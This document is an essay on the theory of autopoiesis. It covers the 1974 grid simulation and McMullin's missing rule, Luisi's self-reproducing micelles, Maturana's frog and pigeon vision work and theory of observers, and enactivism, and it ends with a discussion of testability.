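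A salt crystal in brine also grows, and it can fill in a chipped face. But it is a salt crystal because of how its atoms are arranged, which a single snapshot could show. A snapshot of a cell can't show whether the cell is alive, because that depends on whether its processes continue, and nearly all the same molecules are in place a moment after it dies.

A self-accelerating reaction in a flask doesn't qualify either, because it makes more of its own catalyst but doesn't make the glass that contains it. Steve Battle, a computer scientist, gives the example of an explosion, a runaway chain reaction that nobody would call alive.

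A mule is sterile, which is a problem for definitions of life based on reproduction, but it clearly counts as autopoietic. A virus doesn't, because the infected cell makes all the virus's parts. A mature human red blood cell has expelled its nucleus and lost its machinery for making proteins, so it can't replace its enzymes as they wear out. It works for about four months, and most biologists would call it a living cell, but it doesn't meet the definition of autopoiesis.

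Freezing is a more serious problem for the theory. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where the chemistry of life stops. Maturana and Varela write that if the processes stop, the relations of production vanish. By that reasoning, a frozen embryo is not autopoietic. Yet it can resume development after thawing without being reassembled. Maturana and Varela could say that a non-living thing becomes a living one within minutes when warmed. They could also say that the organisation survives in the arrangement of the parts at rest, but they described crystals that way.

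### Three rules on a grid

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) offered a computer simulation as a minimal case of an autopoietic system. It takes place on a flat grid of squares, each of which is empty or holds a particle of substrate (S), catalyst (K) or link (L). The particles move at random, and three rules govern what happens when they meet.

- Composition, K + 2S → K + L: a catalyst next to two substrate particles turns them into one link and leaves a hole.
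- Concatenation, L + L → L–L: neighbouring links can bond. Each link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Disintegration, L → 2S: any link, whether it has bonds or not, may at random fall apart into two substrate particles.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but catalyst and free links can't. Bonded links stay where they are. Matter cycles between substrate and links, so the number of substrate particles plus twice the number of links never changes.

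The published run starts with a catalyst surrounded by substrate. The catalyst makes links, which bond and form a ring around it within the first six steps. Substrate can still get in, so the catalyst keeps making links, which can't get out. About forty steps later, a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. A free link from inside drifts into the gap and bonds to the loose ends, closing the ring again. Decay can also help a ring form, as in a later run of the same rules, where a badly placed link kept the chain from closing until the link disintegrated at step 16.

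Without repair, no ring would last long. If each link has a one per cent chance of decaying at each step, the chance that a ring of twelve links gets through a hundred steps without losing any is 0.99 to the power 1,200, or about six in a million. A ring that is still there after a few thousand steps probably has none of its original links, so its structure is entirely new although its organisation is the same.

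Strictly, however, the model does not meet the definition, because the network is supposed to produce the components that keep it going and nothing in the model produces the catalyst. If the catalyst disappeared, the ring would decay and nothing would replace it. One could count the catalyst as part of the surroundings, even though it sits inside the ring, but then the ring would depend on something outside the system for all its production. The ring also does nothing for the catalyst, which would make links just as well without the ring.

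### The rule that was missing

More than twenty years later, the engineer Barry McMullin tried to write the program again from the published description. McMullin (1997) checked the algorithm for clarity and internal consistency, compared it with the published runs, and found significant discrepancies. McMullin and Varela (1997) report that the membrane doesn't maintain itself unless the program includes an interaction that the 1974 paper didn't mention. They found this interaction only by going through the unpublished source code of an early version.

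Chain-based bond inhibition is the rule that a free link can't bond while it is next to a link that already has both its bonds. Without this rule, links bond with each other inside the ring, where the catalyst makes them. Since bonded links don't move, the inside fills with fixed fragments, and no free link is left to drift into the gap when the ring breaks. With the rule, links next to the intact wall stay free. If one link in a straight stretch of wall decays, a free link that moves into the gap touches only the two loose ends, each of which has a bond to spare, so it can attach to both.

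So for over two decades, nobody could have reproduced the theory's main demonstration from the paper that announced it. McMullin and Varela sensibly concluded that researchers should publish a model's complete software along with a summary of its results. The missing rule also makes the model a better example of autopoiesis. With the three published rules, the ring only holds its contents in, but the fourth lets it also keep the links inside from clumping, so they remain available to repair it.

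Later models dealt with some of the other shortcomings. In 2000 Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami simulated catalysts that copy themselves as well as making membrane, so their cells could grow and divide. Ruiz Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) went beyond the 1974 model by coupling reactions inside a simulated cell to the movement of molecules through its membrane. A cell that makes more and more molecules behind a closed membrane draws in water until it bursts, so it has to regulate what passes through, a problem that doesn't arise on a grid. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, tried to produce autopoietic systems by artificial evolution, and acknowledge that their simulation fails some of the criteria. McMullin's 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, lists as an open problem how detailed and simplified models relate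 to each other and to work with real chemicals.

In 2015 Randall Beer applied the definition of autopoiesis to patterns in John Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Beer described several persistent patterns as networks of processes that construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries.

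The smallest such pattern is the block, four squares in a two-by-two arrangement. Each square has three neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each square around the block has at most two, so it stays off. If you switch off one of the four, it has three neighbours that are on and comes back at the next step. If you switch off two, the remaining two each have only one neighbour that is on, so they go off as well.

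The block repairs minor damage and dies from major damage, as Maturana and Varela say living things do. But it is also four squares in fixed positions, which matches their description of a crystal. It looks autopoietic if we describe it by the events that re-create it at each step, and like a crystal if we describe it by the positions of its parts. They held that an autopoietic system's identity doesn't depend on an observer, whereas the block's identity depends on which relations the observer decides to count.

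### Soap that makes more soap

In 1989, Varela and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, who worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, proposed that a micelle could be a minimal autopoietic system if a reaction inside it produced the molecules of its own shell. Micelles are tiny clusters that soap-like molecules form in water. Each molecule has a head that mixes with water and a tail that doesn't, so the tails gather on the inside. In an oily liquid, the molecules form reverse micelles, with the heads inside around a droplet of water.

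His group reported such a system in 1990. Its reverse micelles were droplets containing lithium hydroxide. Their shells were made of octanoate, a soap with an eight-carbon chain, and octanol, an alcohol with a chain of the same length. The chemists added octyl octanoate, an oily compound that the hydroxide splits into octanoate and octanol. Both products join the shells, so the number of micelles grows.

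Geometry explains why they multiply instead of swelling. Let V be the total volume of water in the droplets and A the total area of their shells. If there are N equal droplets of radius r, then

V = N · (4/3)πr³ and A = N · 4πr²,

which gives r = 3V/A and N = A³/(36πV²). The amount of water is fixed and each new molecule adds to the area. When the area doubles, the droplets therefore shrink to half their radius, and there are eight times as many of them. (This assumes that each molecule always covers the same area, which is only roughly true.)

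In 1992 the group did something similar in water. They put another oily compound, ethyl caprylate (caprylate is an older name for octanoate), over an alkaline solution, which slowly turned it into soap. Once there was enough soap to form micelles, the micelles took up the oil and brought it into contact with the alkali, which sped up the reaction and the production of micelles. Lowering the pH then let the chemists turn the micelles into vesicles, which are water-filled bubbles with a double-layered wall. Two years later they added oleic anhydride to vesicles of oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil. Each anhydride molecule reacts with a water molecule to give two molecules of oleic acid. The vesicles sped up this reaction and so helped produce more vesicles.

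These systems only grow, whereas the links in the 1974 model also decay. In 2001 Luisi's group added decay with an oxidising agent that makes the oleic acid unfit for membranes. They could then make the quantity of vesicles rise, fall or stay constant for a time, depending on the relative rates of production and destruction.

The constant case is less like a living thing's stability than it may seem. Let M be the amount of membrane. If destruction removes a fraction k of it per hour and production adds an amount p per hour regardless of M, then

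dM/dt = p − kM,

and M returns to p/k after any disturbance. But if the membrane speeds up its own production, the production is aM, so

dM/dt = (a − k)M.

Now M stays constant only if a and k are exactly equal. If a is one percentage point higher, the membrane doubles in about seventy hours, and if it is one point lower, the membrane halves in about the same time. The real kinetics lie somewhere between these extremes, but in either case the chemists set the rates and the vesicles could not adjust them.

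In 1995 the group also put an RNA-copying enzyme inside oleic acid vesicles and added oleic anhydride, so that the RNA and the membrane both multiplied. But the RNA didn't help make the membrane, and neither of them made the enzyme, so the enzyme became more dilute with each division. The 1974 model had the same gap, because nothing in it made the catalyst.

### Recent work

In 2025, Neal Devaraj's group in San Diego published an experiment closer to the 2001 one. They used phospholipids, which make up most of a real cell's membrane. A chemical fuel drove the assembly of phospholipids that were only briefly stable, so a membrane formed and persisted as long as assembly kept pace with breakdown. The cycle also raised the proportion of some lipids in the membrane, and by controlling the cycle the chemists could reversibly change the membrane's physical state.

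In the same year, Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard mixed water with four simple carbon compounds that don't occur in living things, then lit the mixture with green light. The light drove a reaction that made soap-like polymers, which formed vesicles. The vesicles then released material that formed a new generation, which the group considers a simple kind of self-reproduction. The result is striking because the mixture starts out uniform, but the reservation about Luisi's micelles applies here too. The experimenters supply the reactive ingredients ready-made, and the vesicles don't make the agents that drive the reaction.

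Other researchers have started from living cells. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any known organism that grows by itself in the laboratory, by making a reduced genome chemically and transplanting it into an existing cell. Nobody understood what 149 of the genes did. In 2025 a group at the University of Illinois released a simulation of a close relative of this bacterium through its whole cycle of about 105 minutes, in which it copies its DNA, grows and divides. Unlike the ring on the chessboard, this simulation uses measured reaction rates and positions, and researchers can check it against the organism.

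Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis supervised by Randall Beer, develops a theory of autopoiesis for patterns on grids and for "Euclidean automata", which use continuous space. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, want to return to the circularity that interested Varela, whose work they say is not mainstream in biology. They describe living systems as maintaining and modifying their own organisation. Maturana and Varela, by contrast, held that a living thing disintegrates if its organisation changes. They would say that only a caterpillar's structure changes when it becomes a butterfly, because the organisation they mean is common to all living things. Their concept of organisation therefore can't be used to distinguish a caterpillar from a butterfly.

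### Disputes over the definition

Many biologists define life mainly by evolution. A NASA committee in the 1990s defined it as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Maturana and Varela answer that evolution requires reproduction, and reproduction requires something to reproduce, so neither can be what makes a thing alive. This shows that an individual must exist before anything can copy it, but not that the individual must be autopoietic. An RNA molecule that could copy itself would be an individual that reproduces and evolves without a membrane or metabolism.

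They also claimed that nothing is partly autopoietic, and that intermediate stages exist only in our descriptions. This makes the origin of life hard to understand, since chemists look for it in a series of small steps. It also gives a strange result for their own model. When a link decays, the ring opens and no longer encloses the catalyst. If the claim is taken strictly, the autopoietic system ends there and a new one begins when the ring closes. Ignoring short gaps that the network can close would avoid this result, but someone would then have to decide how long a gap may last.

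A partial defence comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman (not the mathematician Louis Kauffman), who in 1971 proposed autocatalytic sets, collections of molecules that catalyse one another's production. A set either contains a catalyst for every member or it doesn't, and one new molecule can complete it, so a gradual accumulation of chemicals can lead to sudden closure. But in real chemistry, how reliably the set keeps going and how much of its own boundary it makes are still matters of degree.

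It is also unclear why a living thing must make its own boundary. Some researchers think that metabolism began in tiny pores in the rock of deep-sea vents. By the definition of autopoiesis, a metabolic network in such a pore would not be alive, however elaborate, because it didn't produce the rock. The best reason for including the boundary is that real membranes are working parts of the network. A bacterium that respires pumps protons out through its membrane, and as they flow back they drive the enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. Puncturing the membrane stops ATP production by this route. That is a good argument for a closed membrane in modern cells, but it doesn't show that the first boundary had to be made by the network inside it, since the vents might also have supplied a difference in proton concentration. Other writers later dropped the physical boundary to apply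 the theory to minds and societies.

The most damaging objection is that autopoiesis does not explain adaptation. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that it explains how a system survives a disturbance, but not how the system tells better conditions from worse ones while it is still surviving. A bacterium in a drop of water with sugar at one end swims towards the sugar long before it starves. The ring on the grid does nothing comparable before it breaks, and once broken it may or may not close.

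Maturana and Varela thought they had covered this by calling autopoietic machines homeostatic, with their own organisation as the variable they keep constant. A thermostat keeps a temperature constant by responding to small departures from it. But by Maturana and Varela's own account, an organisation is either present or gone, so there are no small departures for the system to respond to. Saying that a living thing keeps its organisation constant therefore means only that it is still alive. A cell regulates its structure, such as its acidity and salt content, rather than its organisation.

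Di Paolo's remedy was to add adaptivity, the capacity to monitor such quantities and act before they reach a fatal limit. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos defend the original theory, arguing that adaptive behaviour, thermodynamics and the instability of living matter are in most cases compatible with it. That seems right, but a theory can be compatible with adaptation without explaining it. Ruiz Mirazo and Mavelli come closer to an explanation. They reserve the word "agent" for systems whose internally produced mechanisms do work to counteract the effects of their surroundings, as a cell does when it pumps out salt.

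### Does building one test anything?

Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, described making artificial living things as a way to prove claims about life, and contrasted this with physics, which relied mainly on prediction. Whether this works depends on the claim, and "a physical system is alive if it is autopoietic" is hard to test by building something. Suppose a chemist makes a vesicle that meets every condition. If people agree that it's alive, the claim has passed the test. If they don't, Maturana and Varela could reply with their 1972 complaint that people who can't accept that life is intelligible keep inventing new requirements for it. They also wrote then that the only possible sign of their success would be the reader's agreement that everything living things do depends on autopoiesis.

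Whether a simulation can count as alive also depends on how the definition is worded. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, accepts chemical autopoiesis in physical space as necessary and sufficient for life. On that view no program can be alive, even if it meets the rest of the definition. If the word "physical" is left out, the same program counts as alive.

Attempts to simulate or build autopoietic systems have tested narrower claims. In the clearest case, McMullin refuted the founders' claim, in effect, that composition, concatenation and disintegration are enough to produce a membrane that repairs itself. The simulation needs an extra rule, which anyone can confirm by running the program with and without it. The bacterium with 473 genes is also relevant, because its makers had to put the synthetic genome into a cell that already had a membrane and machinery for making proteins. One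 would expect this if DNA is one component among others in a circular process, but molecular biologists who describe DNA as a program expected it too.

Maturana and Varela made a more ambitious claim, that autopoiesis is sufficient for every biological phenomenon "if the proper non-determinant contingencies are given". Luisi's vesicles could count against this, because they didn't adapt or pass on any inherited variation. But Maturana and Varela didn't list the contingencies, so anything a vesicle fails to do can be attributed to a missing one.

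Predictions could start with damage. We can predict that a block in the Game of Life will survive the loss of any one square but not of any two. A chemist who knew the rates of production, leakage and repair in a vesicle could calculate how large a hole it would survive, then test the calculation by making holes. The theory of autopoiesis doesn't supply such figures, because it is about the organisation of living things, and Maturana and Varela say that the disturbances a living thing can withstand depend on its structure.

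## How did a theory of cells become a theory of observers?

The definition of autopoiesis doesn't mention eyes, brains or words, but Maturana had studied eyes before he tried to define life. His experiments on frogs and pigeons led him to a theory of observers, which he published in 1970, two years before he and Varela published their essay on living systems.

### What a frog can see

A frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves. It will also leap at any small thing that moves like an insect, such as a dangling bit of meat. Earlier researchers had tested the frog's eye by switching small spots of light on and off, and found nerve fibres that respond when a light comes on, when it goes off, or both. In the late 1950s Maturana joined the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they worked with Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter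 Pitts. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) describe showing frogs things that might matter to a frog.

The experimenters put the frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere fourteen inches across, and used a magnet on the outside to move discs, squares and other objects around the inside. An electrode picked up the signals in single fibres of the optic nerve. Almost all the fibres belonged to one of four groups, which responded respectively to sharp edges, moving or still; small dark objects with a curved outline; moving edges; and dimming. All four groups responded in much the same way when the experimenters cut the light to a three-hundredth of its original level.

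The fibres that respond to small dark objects surprised the experimenters most. These fibres ignore a long straight edge. A fibre responds to a dark square wider than the patch of the scene it covers if the square enters corner first, but not edge first. When they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, the fibre didn't respond. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

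They concluded that the eye doesn't send the brain a copy of the light that falls on it. They compared the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports types of cloud to a weather station. Nobody could learn his code by showing him flashes of light. Much of the frog's code is innate. When they cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to their old places in the brain, in the same four layers. They called the contexts built into the frog's vision the "physiological synthetic a priori", after Immanuel Kant's term for knowledge that is about the world but doesn't come from experience.

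This is good evidence that the frog's eye is selective, but not that it is cut off from the world. The experimenters could tell what each fibre responded to because they could see the disc as well as the recording. They also ended by asking whether anyone could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug", which assumes there are bugs to detect. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's 1980 book, Maturana says he and Lettvin had taken for granted an objective reality outside the animal.

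### Pigeons and the names of colours

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues acknowledged in *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog* that their account was incomplete because it left out colour and shading. After returning to Chile, Maturana began recording from pigeons with Samy Frenk in 1961, and Gabriela Uribe joined them in 1964 to study colour vision. They recorded from ganglion cells, the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Many of these cells respond in opposite ways to different parts of the spectrum. Maturana says that they saw nothing fundamentally different from what others had found.

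They ran into trouble when they tried to match the cells' activity to the colours people see, because wavelength is a poor guide to those colours. Light of about 580 nanometres looks yellow, but so does a mixture of red and green light that contains no light of that wavelength. The same light can also look different in different surroundings. Suppose a white lamp and a red lamp shine on a white wall, and you hold your hand in the red beam. The shadow of your hand receives only white light, but it looks greenish.

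Comparing activity in different parts of the retina can explain the green shadow. Suppose the white lamp excites the long-wave and middle-wave receptors by 50 units each, and the red lamp adds 40 and 10. The wall then gives 90 and 60, a ratio of 1.5, while the shadow gives 50 and 50, a ratio of 1, which is two thirds of the wall's. Under the white lamp alone, the wall's ratio is 1, and a piece of green paper on it might give 30 and 45, a ratio of two thirds. The shadow and the paper send different light to the eye, but each has two thirds of the ratio around it, and people call both green.

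Maturana therefore stopped trying to match retinal activity to the light and matched it to people's experience of colour. He says this allowed the three of them to generate the "whole color space of the observer". They published the result in 1968, in what he calls "a very unknown article".

The evidence for this is weaker than his account suggests. The mismatch between colour and wavelength is real, but physicists and painters had known about it since at least the nineteenth century. The recordings came from pigeons, which can't name colours and have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so the link between the cells and the names depended on a theory. The comparison could also happen in the cortex. Barry Lee, who studies the primate retina, notes in a review that results from more complex viewing conditions are hard to relate to the early stages of vision, and that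 the retina's contribution is hard to separate from the cortex's. Some people with healthy retinas lose colour vision after damage to the cortex.

Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, studied similar effects and drew a different conclusion. He lit a display of coloured papers with three projectors and adjusted the projectors until a green paper sent the eye the same mixture of light that a white one had sent before. People still called it green. In *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, Land (1977) proposed that the retina and cortex together compute a colour that correlates with an object's reflectance, the share of light its surface sends back, and doesn't depend on the amount of light reaching the eye.

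So colours can track something outside the observer even when they don't track the light that reaches the eye. On Land's account, the green shadow is a predictable mistake, because in ordinary daylight a patch that reflects relatively little long-wave light usually is a green surface. Maturana was right that retinal activity can track colour names better than wavelengths do, but wavelength was the only property of the world he had compared it with.

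### From a cell to a knower

In 1968 students took over the University of Chile, and Maturana joined them. That September he went to Illinois at von Foerster's invitation. Von Foerster asked him to speak on the neurophysiology of cognition at a symposium on the anthropology of cognition, held in Chicago in March 1969. Maturana decided to leave out nerve impulses and circuits and ask what happens in an organism when it knows something. While preparing the talk, he found that this question had the same answer as his students' question about what living things have in common.

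Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970) starts from the circular organisation that he and Varela later called autopoiesis. A living thing can complete each turn of the circle only if its surroundings supply what the next step needs. In this sense, its organisation predicts that what happened before will happen again, and the living thing disintegrates if the prediction fails. A yeast cell with enzymes for breaking down sugar is in effect predicting sugar. Maturana called acting on such predictions cognition, and concluded that "living as a process is a process of cognition", even in organisms without nervous systems.

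On this account, a nervous system extends cognition rather than creating it. Light changes the cells in a cat's eye, but the sight of a bird changes the cat as a whole, and that sight depends on relations among the activity of many cells. Some animals can also respond to states of their own nervous systems, and an observer is a living thing that does this with language.

The theory of cells became a theory of observers largely through its broad definition of "cognition". If knowing means acting in ways that keep you alive, a bacterium that swims towards sugar knows something. But this definition doesn't distinguish well between being right and being lucky. A frog that snaps at a dangling bit of meat in a laboratory gets a meal, although it was wrong about what it saw.

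### The navigator in the submarine

Maturana then argued that the nervous system is closed. A nerve cell responds only to activity in other cells and affects only other cells. Even muscles fit this pattern, because moving them changes what the senses register, which changes what the muscles do next. He described the nervous system as "open only to modulations through interactions". Outside events can trigger a change in it, but its own structure determines what the change will be. If you press on your closed eye, for example, you see light, because you experience activity in the retina as light, whatever causes it.

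All of this could be true of a jukebox. Its records determine every song it can play, and the customer only selects one. But if it has a hundred records, someone who hears the song can work out which of the hundred buttons the customer pressed. So a response can carry a great deal of information about an event that only triggered it. Maturana himself wrote that outside events "select" an organism's changes of state but don't specify them.

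Maturana also claimed that a nervous system can't distinguish activity that starts inside it from activity that starts outside. In 1970 he made an exception for cases where other events or the results of further actions reveal the source. That exception covers most of waking life. For example, someone who thinks she may be imagining a wall can put out her hand to check. In his 1980 introduction, Maturana left the exception out and said that perception and hallucination could not be distinguished in the closed network.

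Maturana's best-known illustration is a pilot who lands by instruments in absolute darkness. The pilot only keeps the readings within certain limits, so his friends' congratulations bewilder him when he steps out of the plane. In their popular book *The Tree of Knowledge*, Maturana and Varela replaced him with a man who has spent his whole life in a submarine. Observers on the shore congratulate the man by radio for avoiding the reefs, but he doesn't know what a reef is. He has only worked levers to keep certain relations between his dial readings. The submarine is a better example because a pilot who trained in daylight would know what a runway is.

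The navigator can steer well without any picture of a reef, but only because his dials are connected to the sea. In 1996 an Aeroperú airliner took off at night with its air-pressure ports covered by tape that a maintenance worker had forgotten to remove. It hit the Pacific with its altimeter showing about 9,700 feet. If someone blocked the submarine's depth gauge, the navigator could keep his dials at the right readings until he struck the bottom. Maturana places the relation between dials and reefs in the domain of the people on the shore, but the navigator's life depends on that relation even when nobody is watching.

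Maturana's explanation for why the dials usually work is structural coupling, the history of mutual changes by which a system and its surroundings come to fit each other (Maturana 1978, *Biology of Language*). For example, the leather of a new boot stretches where the foot presses, and the foot grows calluses where the leather rubs. After a month they fit, although neither contains a description of the other. This plausibly explains how a fit can arise without anyone planning it. But a cobbler can tell a lot about the foot from the worn boot, so the boot carries information about the foot even if we call the fit "coupling" and not "representation".

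Maturana's strongest argument against representation compares two ways of building a house. One group of thirteen workers has a foreman and a complete set of plans. In another group of thirteen, each worker has a copy of a book that never mentions houses and says only what to do in each position relative to the other workers. The second group also builds a house, though none of them knows it. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems work like the second group's book. This seems right about genes, which contain no drawing of the animal. It is less convincing about nervous systems, because the second group would build the same house even on a swamp, while a frog's nervous system responds to where the fly is now.

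### How observers arise in language

Maturana opened his account of the observer with the words "Anything said is said by an observer", then tried to explain how observers arise. Suppose a mother turns towards a dog and her child looks the same way. Her behaviour has oriented the child towards something in the child's own world. Later the child says "dog" and the mother looks. So far, each has only directed the other's attention. When the child can respond to his own word as he would to an object, and say "I said dog", he has described a description. Maturana says that this makes him an observer. If he can also describe himself as the one describing, he is self-conscious.

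On this view, a word triggers a change in the listener, and the listener's own state determines what that change is, so speaking doesn't transmit anything. Maturana's example is the sentence "They are flying planes", which can refer to pilots or to aircraft. The speaker and the listener each understand it in one way and notice no ambiguity, while someone who overhears it can't tell which they mean. This explains misunderstanding well. But when someone says "dog", people often do end up looking at the same dog, which would be unlikely if the word carried no information about what the speaker saw.

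Maturana claimed too much when he wrote in his conclusions, "I have shown the emergence of the observer." He had assumed the step that turns a speaker into an observer, in which the nervous system interacts with its own states as if they were independent things. Earlier in the same essay, he listed questions that neurophysiologists should try to answer, and the first was how this happens.

### Facts about frogs against facts

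Maturana concluded from this that "There is no object of knowledge." In his view, to know is to be able to act adequately, alone or with others, and a reality of independent things that we can talk about is a fiction. The main objection, which von Foerster's construction claim also met, is that Maturana uses facts about the senses, including facts about retinas, neurons and kittens, to argue that we know nothing about independent things.

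Maturana can give a better reply than von Foerster did. He denied that he was a solipsist and said that there must be some substratum in which our interactions take place, although we can't describe it apart from them. He also accepted that events are predictable within the domains in which we interact. His neurophysiology can then be a set of descriptions that observers share and that work. They predict what an electrode will record and don't need to match anything beyond that. He later called this putting objectivity in parentheses. In *Cognition*, he described language as both his instrument and his problem, which is a fair summary of the position.

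The reply is consistent, but it makes the biology less important. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a sympathetic reader, points out in *Distinguishing the Observer* that refuting the belief in objective knowledge does not require biology. His own argument is that we can check experience only against more experience. The frog experiments add nothing to it, because it would be just as good if the frog's eye sent its brain a perfect copy of the scene.

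Maturana could also use the facts in a reductio, accepting the realist's assumptions to show that they undermine themselves, but the facts are consistent with those assumptions. A realist can agree that the eye selects, just as someone who trusts a road map can agree that it leaves out the trees. To get a contradiction, Maturana would have to show that selection prevents the frog from learning anything about the fly, but his own experiments suggest that the frog learns roughly how large the fly is, where it is and whether it is moving.

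### Two kinds of observer

Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, contrasts Maturana's observer with von Foerster's. Maturana's observer is a product of biology that appears when organisms with suitable nervous systems coordinate their behaviour closely enough. Von Foerster's observer is an assumption about knowledge, because every observation requires someone to make it. If Maturana is right, we can ask when observers first evolved and whether chimpanzees are observers. Von Foerster's assumption doesn't raise these questions, since it holds for any description, whoever makes it.

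The contrast is useful, but neither man fits it exactly. Maturana begins with an observer who is already speaking, and says that what he writes is valid only if his whole theory is valid. Von Foerster said in 1972 that only living organisms qualify as observers, and he used eigenbehaviours to try to explain how an observer comes to have objects. It is fairer to say that both men start by assuming an observer, and that Maturana did more to explain what they had assumed.

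Mixing up the two senses causes trouble when people apply the idea to other things. According to Leydesdorff, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated observation as an operation of systems in general, so that a society could observe. Luhmann said explicitly that societies process meaning and are not alive, but Leydesdorff thinks the word "observer" still made sociologists think of biology and confused them. Maturana's explanation of observers does not cover how a court can record a verdict without eyes or a nervous system.

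### Varela and enactivism

Varela took the theory in a more practical direction. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), written with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, he proposed that organisms enact their worlds, meaning that what they perceive depends on what they can do. The three wanted to avoid both the view that the mind recovers a ready-made world and the view that it projects a world of its own. People who developed this approach call it enactivism, and some kept the link with cybernetics. In *Second‐order cybernetics and enactive perception* (2005), Bishop and Nasuto combined the two in a framework for robotics because they thought that robots produced by simulated evolution still lacked purposes of their own.

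One of the book's examples was bees, which see ultraviolet light, and flowers, many of which have ultraviolet markings. The book presents them as having shaped each other. The biologist Lars Chittka tested the idea in the 1990s by comparing bees with insects and crustaceans whose ancestors had separated from theirs before flowering plants existed. Those animals had similar receptors, so most of the change was probably in the flowers, which adapted to eyes that already existed.

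The claim that perception depends on action has had more success. Maturana and *The Embodied Mind* both cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kitten that had walked put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The kitten that had ridden did neither reliably, although it recovered after moving about freely in the light.

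This doesn't show that the passive kittens couldn't see depth, because they may have seen it and not known what to do about it. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens could learn to avoid the drop without walking if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Work on human babies suggests a better interpretation, that babies can see a drop before they can move about, but moving about teaches them what it means for them. Babies who can't yet crawl notice the difference between a shallow and a deep surface, but don't seem wary of the deep one. In 2013 Audun Dahl, Joseph Campos and colleagues randomly assigned some of these babies to drive a small motorised cart, and they became warier of heights than babies who hadn't driven one.

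A more recent enactive claim is that people can perceive each other partly through the interaction itself, not only through what each works out alone. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) tested this with pairs of blindfolded players who moved cursors along an invisible line on a computer. A player felt a tap on the finger when her cursor crossed her partner's cursor, a stationary object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. She had to click when she thought she had met her partner. About two thirds of the clicks were correct, but at any given tap, players were no more likely to click on the partner than on the lure. More clicks landed on partners because players met them more often. When two cursors meet, both players feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting, whereas the partner doesn't feel a player crossing the lure.

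This is good evidence that the pair's movements account for some of the sorting, but weaker evidence for some enactivists' claim that the interaction is part of perceiving. In 2014 Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami found that players reported the clearest sense of the other's presence when their movements were well coordinated. This correlation would also fit an explanation in which coordination gives each player better evidence and each then decides alone.

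Researchers still disagree about enactivism as a whole. Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio argued in 2022 that it hasn't given cognitive scientists a compelling reason to abandon the view that the mind works by processing representations, and that it is better understood as a philosophy of nature. The experiments so far support them on the first point. A psychologist who thinks babies build a model of their surroundings can accept the result with the carts, because a model of heights is not much use to babies until they have learned what happens when they move.

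## Did the turn make cybernetics less testable?

The experiments with kittens, carts and cursors could have turned out differently. If the kittens that rode in baskets had avoided the drop as well as the ones that walked, Held and Hein would have had to give up their claim. A claim is testable in this sense when people can say beforehand what observation would count against it.

Many worthwhile statements fail this standard, including theorems, definitions and promises. But von Foerster presented his claims as conclusions from physics and neurophysiology, so it is fair to ask what experiment could refute each one.

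### What would count against each claim?

The participation claim, that observers change what they observe, is the easiest to test because an experimenter can vary the observation and keep everything else the same. In a 2013 study, Daniel Schwartz and colleagues sent weekly postcards to randomly selected American households, telling them they were in a study of electricity use. These households used 2.7 per cent less electricity than households that got no postcards, and the effect disappeared when the postcards stopped. Equal use in both groups would have counted against the claim, at least for electricity customers.

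The claim that observers change what they observe is harder to defend when it covers every observation. A historian counting the shops that stood on a street in 1900 can't change how many there were. A defender could reply that she changes what 1900 means to her readers. That is true, but it shifts the claim from the shops to people's idea of them. If that counts as changing what she observes, no observation could count against the claim.

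Under the self-application claim, a complete theory of observers must cover the person who writes it. This follows from the word "complete", so no experiment can refute it, but it can suggest experiments. In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked mathematically trained colleagues to imagine a study of 20 people with a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that 10 more people would give a significant result on their own. The right answer is a little under one half, but the median answer was 85 per cent. Kahneman had noticed that he misjudged small samples too. So they tested a theory of how people misjudge chance on the sort of people who write such theories. The experts could have been exempt, but they made the same mistake.

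The relativity claim is testable if it names a property. In his lecture on order, von Foerster discussed entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and tied its increase to the observer's growing inability to tell states apart. Suppose two containers hold a mole each of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure. Someone with a membrane that lets only one of the gases through can get work out of the mixing, at most

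2RT ln 2 ≈ 3,400 joules

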